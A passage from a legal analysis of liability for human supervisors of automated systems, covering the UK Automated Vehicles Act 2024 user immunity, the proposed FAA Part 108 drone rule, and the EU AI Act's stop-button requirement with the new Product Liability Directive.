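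After ten seconds the car gives its final alert. The user still does nothing, so the car slows down and stops in its lane, and a van hits it from behind. The immunity has ended, and prosecutors could charge the user with careless driving. They would have a strong case, because the user had a clear warning, enough time to respond and the ability to take full control of the car.

Prosecutors must still prove the offence after a user loses the immunity. The Department for Transport says the user becomes responsible for the vehicle's driving once the time to take over ends. That is slightly broader than the Act, which does not automatically treat the user as the cause of everything the car does. The user's own failure to take over is the better basis for a charge.

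The manufacturer still has duties. If the car had swerved into the road workers instead of stopping, it would have broken the rule about dealing safely with an unresponsive user, and the user would again be immune for that act. A stop in a motorway lane is a harder case, because the commissions would accept a controlled stop in lane as the minimum, but a car standing in fast traffic is hardly safe. If the car could have reached the hard shoulder, the regulator should ask why the manufacturer did not design it to do so.

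### A crash without a request

Suppose instead that there are no roadworks, but the car fails to recognise a broken-down lorry and drives into it without prompting the user to take over. The user, who was watching the film, is immune even if an attentive driver would have seen the lorry from 300 metres away. The same immunity would not have covered Vasquez in Tempe, because Uber's car needed constant supervision and so could not have qualified as self-driving.

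If the user looks up 40 metres from the lorry and brakes, they stop being the user-in-charge and become the driver. At 70 mph the car needs about 70 metres to stop, even with hard braking and no reaction time, so it cannot stop in time. Under section 47, the user remains immune for the result of what the car did earlier, unless the collision also results from their driving less well than a careful and competent driver would have in the circumstances. If they had taken control 150 metres away and pressed the accelerator by mistake, they would probably have lost the immunity.

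A more troubling case is a user who sees the lorry in plenty of time and deliberately does nothing. None of the four exceptions applies. A prosecutor could argue that the offence arose from the user's decision, not from how the car was driven, but the wording of section 47 makes that difficult. It seems wrong to protect someone who could have saved a life by touching the brake. The commissions were concerned that any duty to react to events would in practice require users to keep watching. An exception for users who saw the danger and deliberately ignored it would avoid that problem, although prosecutors could rarely prove what a user had seen.

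### Proving that the car was driving

A user who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. If they argue that the car failed to deal safely with their lack of response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the point. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Most of the evidence will be in the car's records, which a company is likely to control. The commissions recommended recording when the feature starts and stops, when it issues a takeover request and when it detects a collision. The government is considering whether to make companies keep the data needed for insurance claims for 39 months, which would cover the three-year limit on personal injury claims. Its plans focus on giving data to insurers and regulators. Users will need the same data to defend themselves, so the rules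 should give them access too.

The government can suspend a vehicle's approval, for example after a serious crash. The official *Explanatory Notes* (2024) state that the human is then an ordinary driver without immunity. But under section 51, a user keeps the immunity if they could not reasonably be expected to know about the suspension, which would not cover someone who ignored a clear message about it.

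### Approval of each feature

The immunity depends on certification. A vehicle first needs ordinary type approval, which covers its technical safety and environmental performance, and then authorisation as a self-driving vehicle. The government's Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both.

To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the self-driving test in section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. It must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. Ministers must set out the details in a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk or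 tired.

Each feature needs its own approval, which specifies where and in what conditions it may operate, how to turn it on and off, and whether it needs a user. A car might need a user on the motorway but none when parking itself in a car park. If the motorway feature is approved only for daylight, the car must detect that it is getting dark, without relying on the user to notice, and then either ask the user to take over or stop safely.

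The British immunity gives users something close to the certification-based trust that De Snaijer proposed for surgeons. It also prevents a manufacturer from using its certificate to shift criminal blame onto the user, which Elish feared could happen. But the certificate has to be sound, because nobody in the car has a duty to catch problems the certifier missed.

After approval, the authorised entity must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The entity must be competent, of good repute and able to pay for software updates and penalties. The government can suspend an approval while it investigates a suspected problem, or withdraw it if the vehicle breaks a traffic rule or no longer passes the test.

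When a vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the Act treats this as a "traffic infraction". The government can order the authorised entity to prevent a repetition, compensate road users or pay a penalty, unless the infraction was wholly the licensed operator's fault. If a shuttle misreads a red light and the operator has also neglected to clean its camera, the authorised entity can still be sanctioned, and the operator can face a separate penalty for breaking the rules that apply to it.

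### Hiding a danger from the government

Companies must give the government the safety information that regulations or official notices require. Section 24 makes it an offence to provide false or misleading safety information or to withhold required information. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

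Section 25 raises the maximum sentence to 14 years if someone dies or suffers serious injury. Suppose a manufacturer's application leaves out test results showing that its car often fails to detect people walking along unlit roads, and one of its cars later kills such a pedestrian. Prosecutors would have to prove that the results would have revealed a greater risk of that kind of accident, but not that the government would have refused approval. The manufacturer could escape conviction for the more serious offence by proving that the omission no longer had a significant effect on the risk, for example because it had since corrected the software.

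This avoids much of the causation problem that Bo identified in prosecuting developers. But the two offences punish companies for misleading the government about their vehicles, not for designing them badly, so a manufacturer that honestly discloses a weakness, obtains approval and then causes a death has committed neither.

Individuals can be guilty too. Companies may have to nominate someone, with that person's consent, to be responsible for safety information. If the company commits an offence, the nominated person commits it too unless they prove they took all reasonable care. A senior manager is guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Anyone who destroys or alters required safety information to keep it from the government, such as a junior employee who deletes a log, also commits an offence.

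These offences cover only what a company tells the government, so a manufacturer could report every weakness to the regulator and still give users a poor explanation of how to take over. The Act does forbid marketing that would confuse people about whether a car is self-driving, and ministers must require takeover requests that users can perceive. The Department for Transport has also asked whether users need special training.

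### Who compensates the victim

The immunity applies only to criminal offences. Compensation comes mainly through the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is already in force, as Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) confirms. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victims, who do not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

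Suppose the driver of the broken-down lorry survives with losses of £600,000. The car's insurer would pay, even though the user is immune and nobody has yet established why the car failed to detect the lorry. If a court found the lorry driver 20% to blame for leaving the hazard lights off, the insurer would owe £480,000.

The insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault. If a court held the manufacturer 75% responsible for the insurer's payment and a repair firm 25%, the insurer could recover £360,000 and £120,000. The Department for Transport describes these claims as based on "negligent acts or omissions". That description is too narrow for claims against the manufacturer, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The insurer must still prove a defect or negligence, and if it cannot, it bears the cost. The insurer, rather than the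 injured person, therefore has to argue the difficult technical dispute with the other company.

The user can also claim for their own injuries from the crash with the lorry, because the car was driving. Ordinary motor policies do not usually cover the injuries of a driver who caused the accident, so whether the car or the human was driving can decide whether the person in the driving seat is compensated. This matters less to people hit by the car, because its insurance must cover them in either case.

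An injured user may receive less compensation if they contributed to the accident, for example by failing to install a software update. A user who ignored a takeover request could face a similar argument. This would reduce the user's own compensation, not that of someone in another vehicle.

### Remote employees have no equivalent immunity

Section 47 does not protect a licensed operator's employee in a control centre, who may have little more than on-off control over a shuttle, because the Act defines a user as someone "in" the vehicle. The Act makes the company responsible for overseeing journeys. It has no individual role like Germany's technical supervisor, with a list of duties and qualifications.

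That gives the employee some indirect protection. The Scottish Law Commission explained that the operator would not need to monitor the road, although its remote staff should respond when a vehicle reports a problem. Like a remote assistant in California, the employee is therefore not obviously careless for missing a danger that the vehicle never reported. Many traffic offences also apply only to someone who is driving, and an employee who only advises the software is probably not driving. The Department for Transport believes that remote advice should not be critical to safety and that the automated system should keep final responsibility for driving.

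The employee's legal position is less clear when they order a stop. Suppose a shuttle reports smoke in the passenger compartment, and the employee stops it immediately, just beyond a blind bend, where a motorcyclist hits it. The Act defines control as control of the vehicle's motion. A prosecutor could argue that the employee controlled the shuttle by stopping it, and was therefore driving. The employee could reply that the software did the braking and steering. The employee's argument seems stronger, but the Act does not settle the point.

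The general criminal law still applies even if the employee was not driving. In England and Wales, an employee whose gross negligence causes a death could be guilty of manslaughter. That charge would be weak in the smoke case if the employee had seconds to decide and no view of the bend. It would be much stronger against an employee who saw the motorcyclist on a screen and ordered the stop anyway.

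The Act also protects a licensed operator's staff, whom the government can require to answer questions about an accident. Prosecutors generally cannot use those answers against the person who gave them, except in cases about false or withheld information and similar offences. The Act provides for separate inspectors, who will investigate accidents to find their causes, not to assign blame.

The Law Commission (2023) proposed a new statutory defence for employees who drive by remote control. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, remote drivers would be subject to the same offences as other drivers but not liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection or faulty equipment. Their companies could face penalties or prosecution instead.

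A similar defence would suit employees who can only approve, refuse or stop. It would protect someone who stopped a shuttle because of a false alarm or a frozen picture, but not someone who ignored an alert for ten minutes while watching television. Full immunity like the user's would be too broad, because responding to alerts is the employee's job.

Operator licences could also prevent some of these cases. The Department for Transport has asked how many vehicles one remote assistant should support, what training assistants need and whether to regulate their hours. The two commissions had recommended that licence applicants explain how they would keep remote staff from becoming bored and inattentive, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of Law Commission recommendations*. If an operator promised in its application to have one assistant for every ten shuttles, then assigned thirty shuttles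 to one assistant, the application would be good evidence in that assistant's favour.

### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the Act starts only when ministers make regulations to that effect, and they have begun with its less central parts.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compensation by insurers under the 2018 Act | In force |
| Wider offence of tampering with a vehicle, now including its self-driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
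| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Ban on calling other vehicles "self-driving" in marketing | Starts on 7 January 2027 |
| User immunity (sections 46 to 49) | Not in force |
| Authorisation, operator licensing and safety-information offences | Not in force |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the Statement of Safety Principles. A consultation on the draft closed on 9 September. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), as of late July the government had not responded to the evidence it had gathered on authorisation, takeover requests and operator licensing. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the remaining regulations.

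Companies can start carrying passengers before then. In May 2026 the government opened applications for a pilot scheme for self-driving taxis and buses, with the first services expected later in the year. A safety driver at the wheel of one of these vehicles does not yet have the new immunity, and prosecutors can charge them like any other driver.

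## The proposed US drone rule: flights no one can steer by hand

In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the sight of the people responsible for them. The proposal, known as Part 108, covers deliveries, crop spraying, surveying and other flights, generally below 400 feet. The person overseeing a flight would give the drone's software general commands, such as to land, but could not steer it by hand.

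Part 108 is not yet law. The FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (2025) received more than a million comments on the proposal. In January 2026 the FAA asked for further comments on right-of-way and on the signals aircraft use to broadcast their positions. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December. For now, companies generally need waivers or exemptions for such flights.

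### Two jobs, no pilot certificate

The existing rules for small drones, Part 107, make a certified remote pilot responsible for each flight and require that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft. According to the National Academies, those rules kept a control link for the remote pilot to use, even on autonomous flights.

Part 108 would divide the pilot's responsibilities between two roles. The operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance with the rules. According to the FAA's fact sheet, flight coordinators would watch over the aircraft and step in when safety required it. Despite the title, the operations supervisor is more like a manager, and the flight coordinator does the job of the supervisors in the earlier cases.

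Neither would need a pilot certificate, although the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that both would undergo background and watchlist checks. The FAA explains in the proposal's preamble, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous, and that the industry increasingly depends on technology, not on people stepping in, to keep flights safe. A certificate that tests flying skill would therefore be of little use to someone who never flies the aircraft.

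That reasoning justifies dropping the flying test, but not necessarily every individual qualification. American airline dispatchers never touch an aircraft's controls, yet they need an FAA certificate because they share responsibility with the captain for planning a flight and deciding whether it can continue safely. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette draws on experience as a licensed dispatcher to argue for stricter accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. A coordinator who decides where a failing drone should land makes a similar decision.

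Under Part 108, the operating company would have to train its staff and make sure they were qualified. Commercial UAV News describes this as a move from certifying individuals to holding organisations accountable. Britain similarly plans to license the companies that run driverless services. AirData, which sells drone management software, describes the operations supervisor as the "final authority" on safe operation, a role that belongs to the pilot in command on a crewed aircraft. An operations supervisor may be at home when a battery fails, so the company needs to tell coordinators beforehand what they may do without asking.

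### A failing battery

Suppose a drone is carrying medicine across a suburb at 250 feet. Its coordinator, in an office 30 miles away, is watching eleven other drones on the same map. The drone's symbol turns red, and a warning appears that its battery has about four minutes left. The depot is six minutes away, so the software proposes an emergency landing in a fenced field two minutes away that the company surveyed in advance.

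The available commands would depend on the manufacturer's design. Suppose there are four: go to the field, hold position, return to the depot or land immediately. The software keeps the drone level, controls the motors and avoids obstacles. If the coordinator does nothing, the drone flies to the field and lands.

The descent takes 40 seconds, so the drone needs 160 of its remaining 240 seconds to reach the field and land. If hovering uses power as fast as flying does, the coordinator can hold the drone for up to 80 seconds and still land it at the field. The software should refuse an order to return to the depot, because the drone would run out of power on the way.

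Suppose the coordinator checks a camera and sees children playing football in the field. The drone is hovering above a road, with an empty car park 50 metres to one side. A skilled pilot with manual controls and a clear picture could land in the car park. The coordinator can do so only if the manufacturer has provided a command for choosing a new landing place. Otherwise, the coordinator must choose between the field where the children are playing and the road.

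If the coordinator chooses the road and the drone hits a cyclist, a negligence claim against the coordinator would be weak, because every available command put someone at risk. The claimant would do better to question why the company chose a field where children play and why the manufacturer provided no way to choose another site. If the software had offered a second, empty site and the coordinator never looked at the camera, the claim would be much stronger, because the coordinator had 80 seconds to look.

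These commands are more than on-off control because they can change where the flight ends. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, a choice between two landing sites is a real query. But a fault can remove most of that control. Once the battery is failing, the depot is no longer an option, and a coordinator without a second site can do little more than let the drone continue or order it down.

A drone in the air also has no simple equivalent of a stop button. If its motors stopped at 250 feet, it would hit the ground about four seconds later at about 86 mph, ignoring air resistance. To stop safely, it has to keep flying until it can land in an empty place.

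### Approving the company and the aircraft

Smaller or lower-risk companies could apply for an operating permit. Companies that have larger fleets or fly over more densely populated areas would need an operating certificate. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) lists eight kinds of permit, for purposes such as package delivery, farming and flight testing. Seven of them limit fleet size, with maximums from one to 100 aircraft.

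Before issuing a certificate, the FAA would review the planned flights in detail. The company would also need a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and reducing risks. Arizona required nothing similar of Uber before the crash in Tempe.

The manufacturer would submit a declaration to the FAA that the drone complies with industry standards the agency has accepted. According to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, this "airworthiness acceptance" would replace the traditional case-by-case certification that airliners go through. Manufacturers would also have to provide maintenance instructions and keep addressing safety problems after sale.

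A manufacturer's declaration is weaker evidence of safety than the tests that Germany's KBA carries out itself, because the manufacturer is vouching for its own product. De Snaijer's certification-based trust required approval by a competent authority, so it would not clearly extend to a drone accepted on a declaration. Even so, a coordinator cannot repeat the manufacturer's tests, and could reasonably rely on the declaration until the screen showed signs of a fault.

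The FAA would separately certify companies that supply data to help drones keep clear of other aircraft. The Transportation Trades Department (2025), a group of American unions, objected that keeping aircraft apart would depend on automated data services instead of air traffic controllers. If two drones collided because a service reported the wrong position, the coordinator might have had no sign of danger, and an injured person could also sue the data company.

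### How many drones one person can watch

A company with a permit for 100 drones could not necessarily assign them all to one coordinator. Section 108.210(b) of the proposal would bar companies from giving a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions, but it sets no number. According to Flying, the FAA would consider proposals to fly several drones at once case by case.

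The reference to emergencies could make a large difference. Suppose each drone needs two minutes of attention once every 50 flying hours. A coordinator with 20 drones would then be busy for an average of 48 seconds an hour, and the company might be tempted to add more drones. But if a thunderstorm arrives and all 20 need a 30-second decision at the same time, the last one waits nine and a half minutes. The drone with the failing battery would have crashed by then unless it could land without help.

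A company should therefore plan for a fault that affects the whole fleet, and let one coordinator supervise many drones only if all the drones can reach a safe state without the coordinator's response. If it plans for the average workload instead, it will have a poor defence when a coordinator is overwhelmed, while the coordinator will have a good one.

### Whether to keep manual control

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that industry groups and many operating companies warned that the proposal would effectively rule out traditional piloting. *Part 108*, by the drone pilot training company Drone U, recommends that pilots or supervisors keep a manual override for "degraded conditions", when automatic systems are not working properly. The car park shows why this matters, since software can only use the landing places and commands that someone thought to give it, while a pilot can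 improvise.

The FAA replies that safety on these flights should come from the technology. A manual override may also work poorly in practice. A coordinator in a distant office sees the drone through a camera, after a network delay, and may be responsible for eleven others. Steering one by hand would mean neglecting the rest. Flying skills also fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned, so a coordinator who had not flown by hand for a year could easily make matters worse. Requiring companies to keep their coordinators in practice would in effect require them to employ pilots again.

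The objection is much more persuasive for a pilot who flies one drone at a time, for example to inspect a bridge. Another article on DroneXL (2025) proposes keeping most of Part 108 but adding a separate category for low-risk flights, which a certified pilot would fly by hand or along a simple programmed route. This compromise seems sensible because such a pilot has the skill and attention to use manual control. Many companies already fly this way under Part 107 waivers, and DLA Piper reports complaints that the proposed rule would end new waivers without offering a clear way to move to the new system.

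Organisations representing pilots of crewed aircraft have different concerns. According to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, they criticise the lighter training for drone staff, the drones' ability to detect other aircraft, and the right-of-way that drones would have over crewed aircraft in some airspace. Giving a remote coordinator manual control would do little to solve these problems. For example, a coordinator who cannot see an approaching helicopter would not know to steer away from it.

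As with the shuttle attendants in Las Vegas, giving coordinators more control would also expose them to more blame. A coordinator who had a joystick but failed to act while the drone was above the car park, or hit a lamp post while landing it, could no longer argue that every available option was dangerous.

### Who compensates the cyclist

Part 108 would establish whom the FAA can hold responsible for breaking aviation rules, but it might not settle who must compensate the cyclist. That is mainly a matter for state law, and federal aviation law expressly preserves other legal remedies.

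Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports an industry view that making companies responsible would relieve pilots of undue personal liability. This view is more convincing for FAA enforcement than for negligence. A coordinator has no certificate for the FAA to suspend, but can still owe a duty of care to people on the ground, as a ski-lift attendant does to passengers. If the coordinator was careless, the company would normally be liable as the employer.

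Federal rules could still affect what counts as careless. In *Abdullah v. American Airlines* (1999), a case about passengers injured in turbulence, a federal appeals court held that federal law sets the standard of care for aviation safety, while state law provides the compensation. Other courts have taken a narrower view of federal law. Under *Abdullah*, the cyclist could use section 108.210(b) against a company that gave a coordinator too many drones. The company could answer that the FAA had approved its staffing, but this defense would be weak if it had assigned more drones than it told the FAA it would.

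A declaration of compliance is also unlikely to protect the manufacturer from every claim. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the same appeals court held that federal approval of an aircraft's design did not automatically bar a claim that the design was defective. If FAA approval does not automatically bar such a claim, a manufacturer's own declaration should not either.

Some victims might not need to prove carelessness. New Jersey makes aircraft owners strictly liable for injuries to people on the ground, although a court might have to decide whether that law covers drones. Most states require proof of negligence. In those states, the cyclist would benefit from the proposal's reporting rules, which cover unplanned landings and any event that causes more than $500 of property damage. Companies would also have to keep records of training and mechanical problems.

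Moving responsibility to the company gives little protection to someone who runs a company alone. A farmer who sprays crops with one drone may be the operating company, the operations supervisor and the flight coordinator. Under Part 108, the farmer would not need a pilot certificate but would have no separate employer to pay a claim.

### An earlier argument about air traffic control

More than a decade ago, the European ALIAS project examined who should be liable as software took over more of air traffic controllers' work. Giuseppe Contissa, Giovanni Sartor and other lawyers and engineers on the project argued for a similar shift of liability, from individual controllers towards the organisations that use the software and the manufacturers that build it.

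Controllers traditionally watch the traffic, notice when two aircraft are on course to meet and tell the pilots what to do. If software finds the conflict and chooses the solution, the controller may have only a few seconds to approve it and no independent way to check it. It is then hard to call the controller careless for accepting a bad solution. The organisation decided how to use the software and how many people to put on duty, and the manufacturer could test the software against thousands of traffic patterns.

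The argument is weaker if controllers still have the time and information to overrule the software. A controller who can see that the software's solution sends two aircraft towards each other should reject it, however automated the system is. Liability should therefore depend on what the controller could do in the particular case, not on the general level of automation.

A mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 shows that an organisation can be at fault even when an air traffic controller makes the last mistake. A controller working alone for the Swiss company Skyguide noticed late that two aircraft were converging and told one to descend. Its crew obeyed, despite an instruction to climb from their automatic collision-avoidance system. The other aircraft was also descending, on its own system's instructions, and all 71 people aboard both aircraft died.

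The controller's colleague was resting, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual collision warning. German investigators found that Skyguide had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of negligent homicide.

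## The European Union's stop-button requirement and product liability rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build a stop button or something similar into AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act covers many industries, unlike the German, British and American rules, which each deal with one kind of vehicle or aircraft. It places duties on companies and leaves compensation to other laws. The most important of these is a new EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026.

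### Which systems need a stop button, and from when

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems used for sensitive purposes such as credit scoring, recruitment, policing or running an electricity supply. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and cable cars. A camera system that warns a chairlift attendant when someone boarding has not sat down properly could belong to this second group.

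The stop-button requirement would not apply directly to most of the machines in the earlier cases. Road vehicles, trains and civil aircraft have their own EU safety laws, though the EU must take the requirement into account when it writes new rules for those industries. The Act also excludes AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

The stop-button requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed both dates. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to Leaseurope, which represents Europe's leasing industry. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen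 Problem*, criticizes the amendments for delaying the rules without changing much of their substance.

### What the companies must do

The Act calls the manufacturer the "provider" and the operating company the "deployer". The supervisor is a person the deployer has assigned to "human oversight".

Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, guard against relying on it too much, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

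Article 13 requires the manufacturer to supply clear and complete instructions. Under Article 26, the operating company must follow them, monitor the system, and choose supervisors who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities.

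The company therefore has its own duty to stop, which applies over a longer timescale than the supervisor's. The chairlift attendant stops the lift when a child is hanging from a seat. If the camera has missed three such children in a week, the company must stop relying on it.

Perez finds several gaps in this scheme. The Act does not define a safe state or specify who may restart a system and on what evidence. Public authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but none has the power to use the built-in stop. The company's duty to suspend also depends on it noticing a danger, and much of what it knows about the system comes from the manufacturer.

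### What a supervisor would need to know

A reasonable decision to stop depends on the four quantities in the stopping rule. Articles 13 and 14 only partly cover each of them.

| Quantity | What the manufacturer must provide | What the Act does not expressly require |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if the system runs on (p) | Tested accuracy, and foreseeable conditions that affect it | How often each kind of alarm is genuine |
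| Size of that harm (H) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | How many people a particular fault could hurt |
| Share of the harm a stop would avert (e) | A description of the oversight measures | How long the system takes to stop |
| Cost of stopping (S) | A stop that leads to a safe state | Where the system comes to rest, and whom the stop could endanger |

An accuracy figure can mislead an attendant about p. Suppose the chairlift camera checks 10,000 boardings a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 9 of the dangerous boardings and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It classifies about 99% of boardings correctly but raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. An attendant who has heard only the 99% figure will not expect so many false alarms and may start ignoring the alarms within days.

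A court could still decide that instructions without such information were incomplete or unclear. But the manufacturer gives the instructions to the company, and the attendant may never see them. If the manual gave the stopping time and the company left it out of the training, the attendant has a good defence and the company may have breached Article 26.

### Whether a stop button is effective oversight

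Chiodo and colleagues argue that a person who can only stop a system is not overseeing it effectively. Such a person may see only the output of a black box, so they often cannot tell whether it violates anyone's rights. The paper recommends that regulators publish guidance naming the kinds of human involvement that satisfy the law. It favors involved interaction, in which the machine consults the human along the way. It also advises companies to design the human's role together with the rest of the process, rather than adding a person at the end, and to expect no more of that person than their skills allow.

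This argument is persuasive for decisions about people. If a credit score unfairly penalises applicants from a poor district, a bank employee who can only block the decisions leaves them without loans, so someone has to be able to correct the decisions.

The argument is much less persuasive for a machine that is about to injure someone. At Davis station, someone needed to press the escalator's stop button, and more elaborate choices would have taken time. Chiodo and colleagues themselves describe stopping as a crucial safety role, and the measures Article 14 requires need only suit the system and its risks. A chairlift attendant with a clear view, good training and a stop that leaves passengers safely in their seats could well satisfy it. An attendant in a back room who saw only a green light could not, because Article 14 also requires that supervisors be able to notice when something is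 wrong.

One of the paper's examples shows that giving a person more to do can make things worse. When the fire alarm at Notre-Dame in Paris went off in April 2019, it sent a message to an employee instead of calling the fire brigade. The employee was on his third day in the job and working alone. He sent a guard to check, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues class this as endpoint action, which in their scheme involves the human more than a stop button does. The cathedral would have been better off with an alarm that called the fire brigade automatically and a person who could cancel the call.

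### The SCHUFA judgment

Chiodo and colleagues find support in a judgment on data protection. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person and rest solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, a dispute about her score reached the EU's Court of Justice. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on the score.

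The paper treats this as a ruling on human oversight. The bank's staff were supposed to use their judgement, but by only passing on the score they had returned to trivial monitoring. The software could have prevented this by showing them questions as it worked, such as whether the applicant's postcode was relevant. That might help, though staff in a hurry could answer as mechanically as they had accepted the scores.

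The paper also states that SCHUFA broke the law, which goes further than the judgment. The Court of Justice was answering a question from a German court, which still had to decide whether an exception in German law applied.

The judgment establishes that a company cannot call a decision human just because a person could have blocked it. A stop button can still be useful as a safety measure. A lift attendant who stops the machine twice a year has plainly not decided how it runs, which is what matters under Article 22, but may have prevented two injuries. A court hearing a negligence claim considers who could have prevented an injury.

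### Explanation and blame

According to Chiodo and colleagues, there is an unavoidable trade-off between understanding how a machine reached its result and tracing who caused the harm. Each query the machine sends to the human reveals something about how it reached its result, but a long exchange makes blame harder to trace. With a stop button, blame is easier to trace, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden.

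How well people can explain a machine depends on the machine itself as well as on how often it requests human input. A ski lift attendant, for example, can only slow or stop the lift, so their part in an accident is easy to identify, and any engineer can explain how the lift works.

The other half of the trade-off is also less fixed than the paper suggests. If the company has kept a log, an investigator can rerun the software with one of the human's answers changed and see whether the result changes. This works well unless the changed answer leads to new questions. The investigator then has to guess how the person would have answered them, and the difficulty the paper describes returns.

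### Why the Act does not decide who pays

The AI Act puts no duties on supervisors as such. An employee who presses stop too late has not broken Article 14 or Article 26, because those articles bind the manufacturer and the operating company. But someone who is self-employed, such as a doctor who uses a diagnostic system in their own practice, is both deployer and supervisor and would have the responsibilities of both.

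Authorities will enforce the high-risk duties mainly with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An injured person receives none of that money. The Act creates no claim for damages and leaves existing rights to compensation unchanged, so a claim against the attendant depends on national negligence law.

The Act can still influence such a claim. If the company gave the attendant no training, its breach of Article 26 is good evidence that the company was careless and that the attendant was not. But the company's compliance does not prove that the attendant took care, and an attendant who was well trained and had authority to stop the lift has less excuse for watching a film.

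The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made fault easier to prove by letting victims demand evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, once victims had proved fault, courts would also have presumed that it caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rules for negligence claims against operating companies and supervisors therefore still differ between member states.

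### Claims over a defective product

The EU agreed on a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and settles an old argument by treating software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine or on a remote server. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Suppose the chairlift's camera software also relays the attendant's stop command. A skier is hanging from a chair, and the attendant hesitates for five seconds before pressing the button. The software then takes eight seconds to pass the command on. At the speed of the lift at Whiteface Mountain, the skier travels another 18 metres during those eight seconds. The skier falls and suffers losses of €800,000.

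The skier can sue the manufacturer of the lift, the developer of the software as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the importer if a manufacturer is outside the EU. A company that substantially modified the lift after its sale also counts as a manufacturer. The attendant and a company that only runs the lift do not count as manufacturers, so the skier can sue them only under other law.

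Under the directive, a third party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the victim's own carelessness can. The manufacturers therefore cannot pay the skier less on the grounds that the attendant was slow. If a court held the operating company 40% responsible because of its attendant, the skier could still recover the full €800,000 from the software developer. The developer could then try to recover €320,000 from the operating company under national law. These rules make it difficult for a manufacturer to use the supervisor as a moral crumple zone in a claim under the directive.

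The skier must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But once the skier has made a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the log of stop commands, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses to disclose it, if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the skier only has to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

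The rule about mandatory safety requirements connects the directive to the AI Act, because a high-risk product without a working stop could be presumed defective once Article 14 applies. Article 14 will not apply to a chairlift camera before August 2028, so until then the skier would need to rely on other safety rules. Bad instructions can also make a product defective, so a manual that never mentioned the eight-second delay would strengthen the skier's claim.

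The directive helps an attendant whom the skier sues for negligence much less, because its right to demand evidence belongs to people claiming compensation for a defective product. The attendant may need the same log to prove that they pressed the button in time, but would have to rely on national procedure to get it.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not the refusal of a loan. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still govern a machine sold in 2025.

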